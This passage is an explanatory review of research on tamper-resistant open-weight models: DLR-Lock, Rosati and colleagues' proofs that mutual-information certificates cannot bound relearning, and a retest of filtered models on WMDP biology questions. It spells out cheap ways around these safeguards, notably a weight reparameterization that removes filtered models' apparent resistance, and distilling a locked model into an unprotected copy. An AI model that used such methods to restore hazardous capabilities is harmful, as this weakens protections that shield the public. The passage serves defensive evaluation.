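A defence can also make each step take more computation. Sakamoto and colleagues recommend this because they think both simple and complicated changes to the weights have problems. An informed attacker can recognise and reverse a change that follows a simple pattern. To find a more complicated change, the developer has to use gradient descent to search for weights from which gradient descent works badly. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this search on a tiny image classifier, with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, and never found weights that hindered gradient descent as much as the ones they could write down by hand.

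Their own method, DLR-Lock, changes the model's architecture. A program that runs a model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but training normally has to keep them to compute the gradient. DLR-Lock replaces certain large blocks with long chains of about 140 to 150 thin layers each, with roughly the same number of weights in total. Running the model takes about the same amount of arithmetic as before, but training has to store many more intermediate results.

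Sakamoto and colleagues prove that this increases the resources needed for fine-tuning by a factor at least proportional to d/r, where d is the width of the model and r is the width of the thin layers' bottleneck. For a width of 1,024 and a bottleneck of 32, d/r is 32. But the bound holds only for an attacker who fine-tunes in the simplest way and keeps every intermediate result in memory. A standard memory-saving technique avoids much of the increase in exchange for about a third more arithmetic.

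For stronger attacks, Sakamoto and colleagues report measurements instead of a proof. The locked version of a 600-million-weight Qwen3 model needed 4.8 times as much training text as the original to reach the same loss. Counting the locked version's extra arithmetic, that took 6.4 times as much computation. The locked version never matched the original's best loss. They call 6.4 a floor, but they measured it on one small model, with ordinary text and four learning rates.

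A factor of 6.4 would raise the cost of Qi and colleagues' attack from $0.20 to $1.28. Honest users' costs would rise by the same factor, and the locked model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. An attacker can also convert the model back to its original design. This costs about as much as locking it did, but anybody can then share the unlocked copy.

### Knowing nothing and learning fast

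SpecDef and DLR-Lock leave any dangerous knowledge in the model. Developers can avoid that problem by filtering the knowledge out of the training data. But in October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that a model that knows nothing about a subject doesn't necessarily need a lot of training to learn it.

They measure knowledge with mutual information, which is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. They consider two versions. The first is the information that a model's weights contain about a harmful dataset. This is zero if the developer removes the whole dataset and trains only on independent data, but the model may still learn a lot about the same subject from other text. The second is the information that the model's internal representation of a question contains about the right answer. If this is zero, nobody can read the answer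 off the representation by any method.

Their argument begins with the fact that many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Rewriting a model from one such set to another can't change what it reveals, so both kinds of mutual information stay the same. But it can change how the model learns. Suppose the new weights are Aθ, where A is an invertible matrix. In terms of the old weights, plain gradient descent on the new ones becomes

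θ ← θ − η × P × ∇L(θ), with P = A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ

If A multiplies one group of weights by 8 and divides another by 8, the first group learns 64 times more slowly and the second 64 times faster.

A certificate based only on mutual information must be the same for all these equivalent versions, so it can't guarantee more relearning steps than the fastest version needs. One rewrite cut relearning from 280 steps to 25.

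That still leaves the possibility that even the fastest version is slow. A very small example rules this out as a general rule. Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the right answer be X itself. The model answers aX, and its developer releases it with a = 0. It always answers zero, so it reveals nothing about the right answer. Its loss on any set of examples is

½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the gradient is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, where the model is always right. A separate part of the same model could keep doing useful work, unaffected. So no certificate that depends only on mutual information and covers models like this one can guarantee that an attack takes more than one step.

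The model learns so quickly because the input already contains what it needs, and only the last connection is missing. Something similar could happen in a language model that has learned a lot of ordinary biology.

A model released with zero information about the answer may also learn nothing from fine-tuning. Suppose the model outputs abX, and the developer releases it with a = 0 and either b = 0 or b = 1. Neither release reveals anything about the answer. With b = 1, the model learns the task in one step of gradient descent, but with b = 0, every gradient is zero and the weights never change.

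A model can also keep information that hardly affects its behaviour. Rosati and colleagues consider a model with a single weight, which starts at zero and is trained on one harmful example and then 50 safe ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends up at plus or minus 0.0005. The harmful example's label can still be read with certainty from the weight's sign, but the model behaves almost as if it had never been trained on that example.

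### Retesting Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues then tried this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtering biology out of the original training data made the knowledge hard to put back. Rosati's team trained the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one on 1,173 WMDP biology questions, using plain gradient steps on small batches for 293 updates, or about one pass through the questions. They tested the models on 100 other questions and repeated everything three times with the training questions in a different order.

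They also rewrote both models without changing their answers, so that the filtered one would learn faster and the unfiltered one more slowly.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
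| Filtered, rewritten to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, the rewrite removed the whole difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. The unfiltered model, when rewritten to learn slowly, even looked more resistant than the filtered model as released. The rewrite takes a single pass over some of the weights and needs no training data, so it adds almost no computation to an attack. In their February experiments, Rosati and colleagues also found that the learning rate mattered a great deal. The filtered model was still at 48% after 510 steps at one rate, but passed 60% after about 126 steps at triple that rate.

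This experiment does not fully support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular set of weights that O'Brien and colleagues released. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. With only 100 test questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, so the gap could be due to chance, but it could also be due to the missing knowledge. The filtered model's score fell by 15 points between the training questions and the new ones, compared with nine for the unfiltered model, as one would expect if it had memorized more of the answers.

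The attack was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which took about 10,000 steps and used specialist text instead of multiple-choice questions. The formula for P holds for plain gradient descent, and optimisers such as AdamW need their own analysis. Somebody should repeat the longer attack on the rewritten model. Until then, filtering still looks like the best defence for dangerous facts, but the number of steps a model has resisted is weaker evidence than it seemed. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues say, more moderately, that their result limits what filtering alone can certify, not whether it is useful.

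### Could any minimum cost be proved?

A theorem that excluded every cost guarantee would have to show that an attacker can make any useful model harmful at little cost, whatever its developer did. Nobody has proved anything like that. The claim is false for useless models, because a file of random numbers gives an attacker no head start over training from scratch. It is hard to keep a model useful for biology students without giving a head start to somebody who wants a weapon.

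Nobody has proved, for any useful language model, that every successful attack requires substantial resources. Rosati and colleagues explain that a proof about training steps would have to limit how much progress the attacker can make at every point along every permitted path, including after the model's internal features have changed. A measurement taken at release can't establish such a limit without further assumptions.

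A lower bound on the data an attacker needs may be more promising than one on the number of fine-tuning steps. Fine-tuning can't create information that is in neither the model nor the training data. Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on 1,000 independent choices, each with four equally likely options, and the released model reveals nothing about them. For the fine-tuned model to get them all right, the attacker's data must supply at least 2,000 bits about those choices. This is true for any optimiser, number of steps or way of rewriting the weights. The one-step example is consistent with this bound because the attacker's data in that example contains the right answers.

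Such a bound would be easy to prove but hard to use. Two thousand bits is 250 bytes, about two or three sentences of text, so the protection would come from the information being hard to find, not from its quantity. If it is in a published paper, the attacker can download it. The assumption that the model reveals nothing is also hard to check, because scientific facts are related and a good model may infer the missing ones from what it knows. The bound is practically worthless for refusals, because the model already has the knowledge it needs to comply.

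Another possibility is to release a model in a form that people can run but not retrain. Rosati and colleagues mention two techniques, hardware attestation and functional encryption. With hardware attestation, a chip proves what software it is running, so a developer could encrypt the weights and give the key only to chips that run an approved program. Functional encryption lets someone learn the result of one computation on encrypted data and nothing else. In principle, functional encryption could give a guarantee based on cryptography, but current methods are far too slow for a large language model.

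These methods work by denying users access to the weights. Users would lose much of what they value in open models, including the freedom to inspect them, adapt them and run them on any machine. The guarantee would also depend on every chip staying secure, because anyone who extracted the weights from one could publish them, and the developer couldn't take them back. Even if the chips were perfectly secure, an attacker could collect the model's answers and train an unprotected model to imitate them. Sakamoto and colleagues put the cost of doing this close to that of training from scratch.
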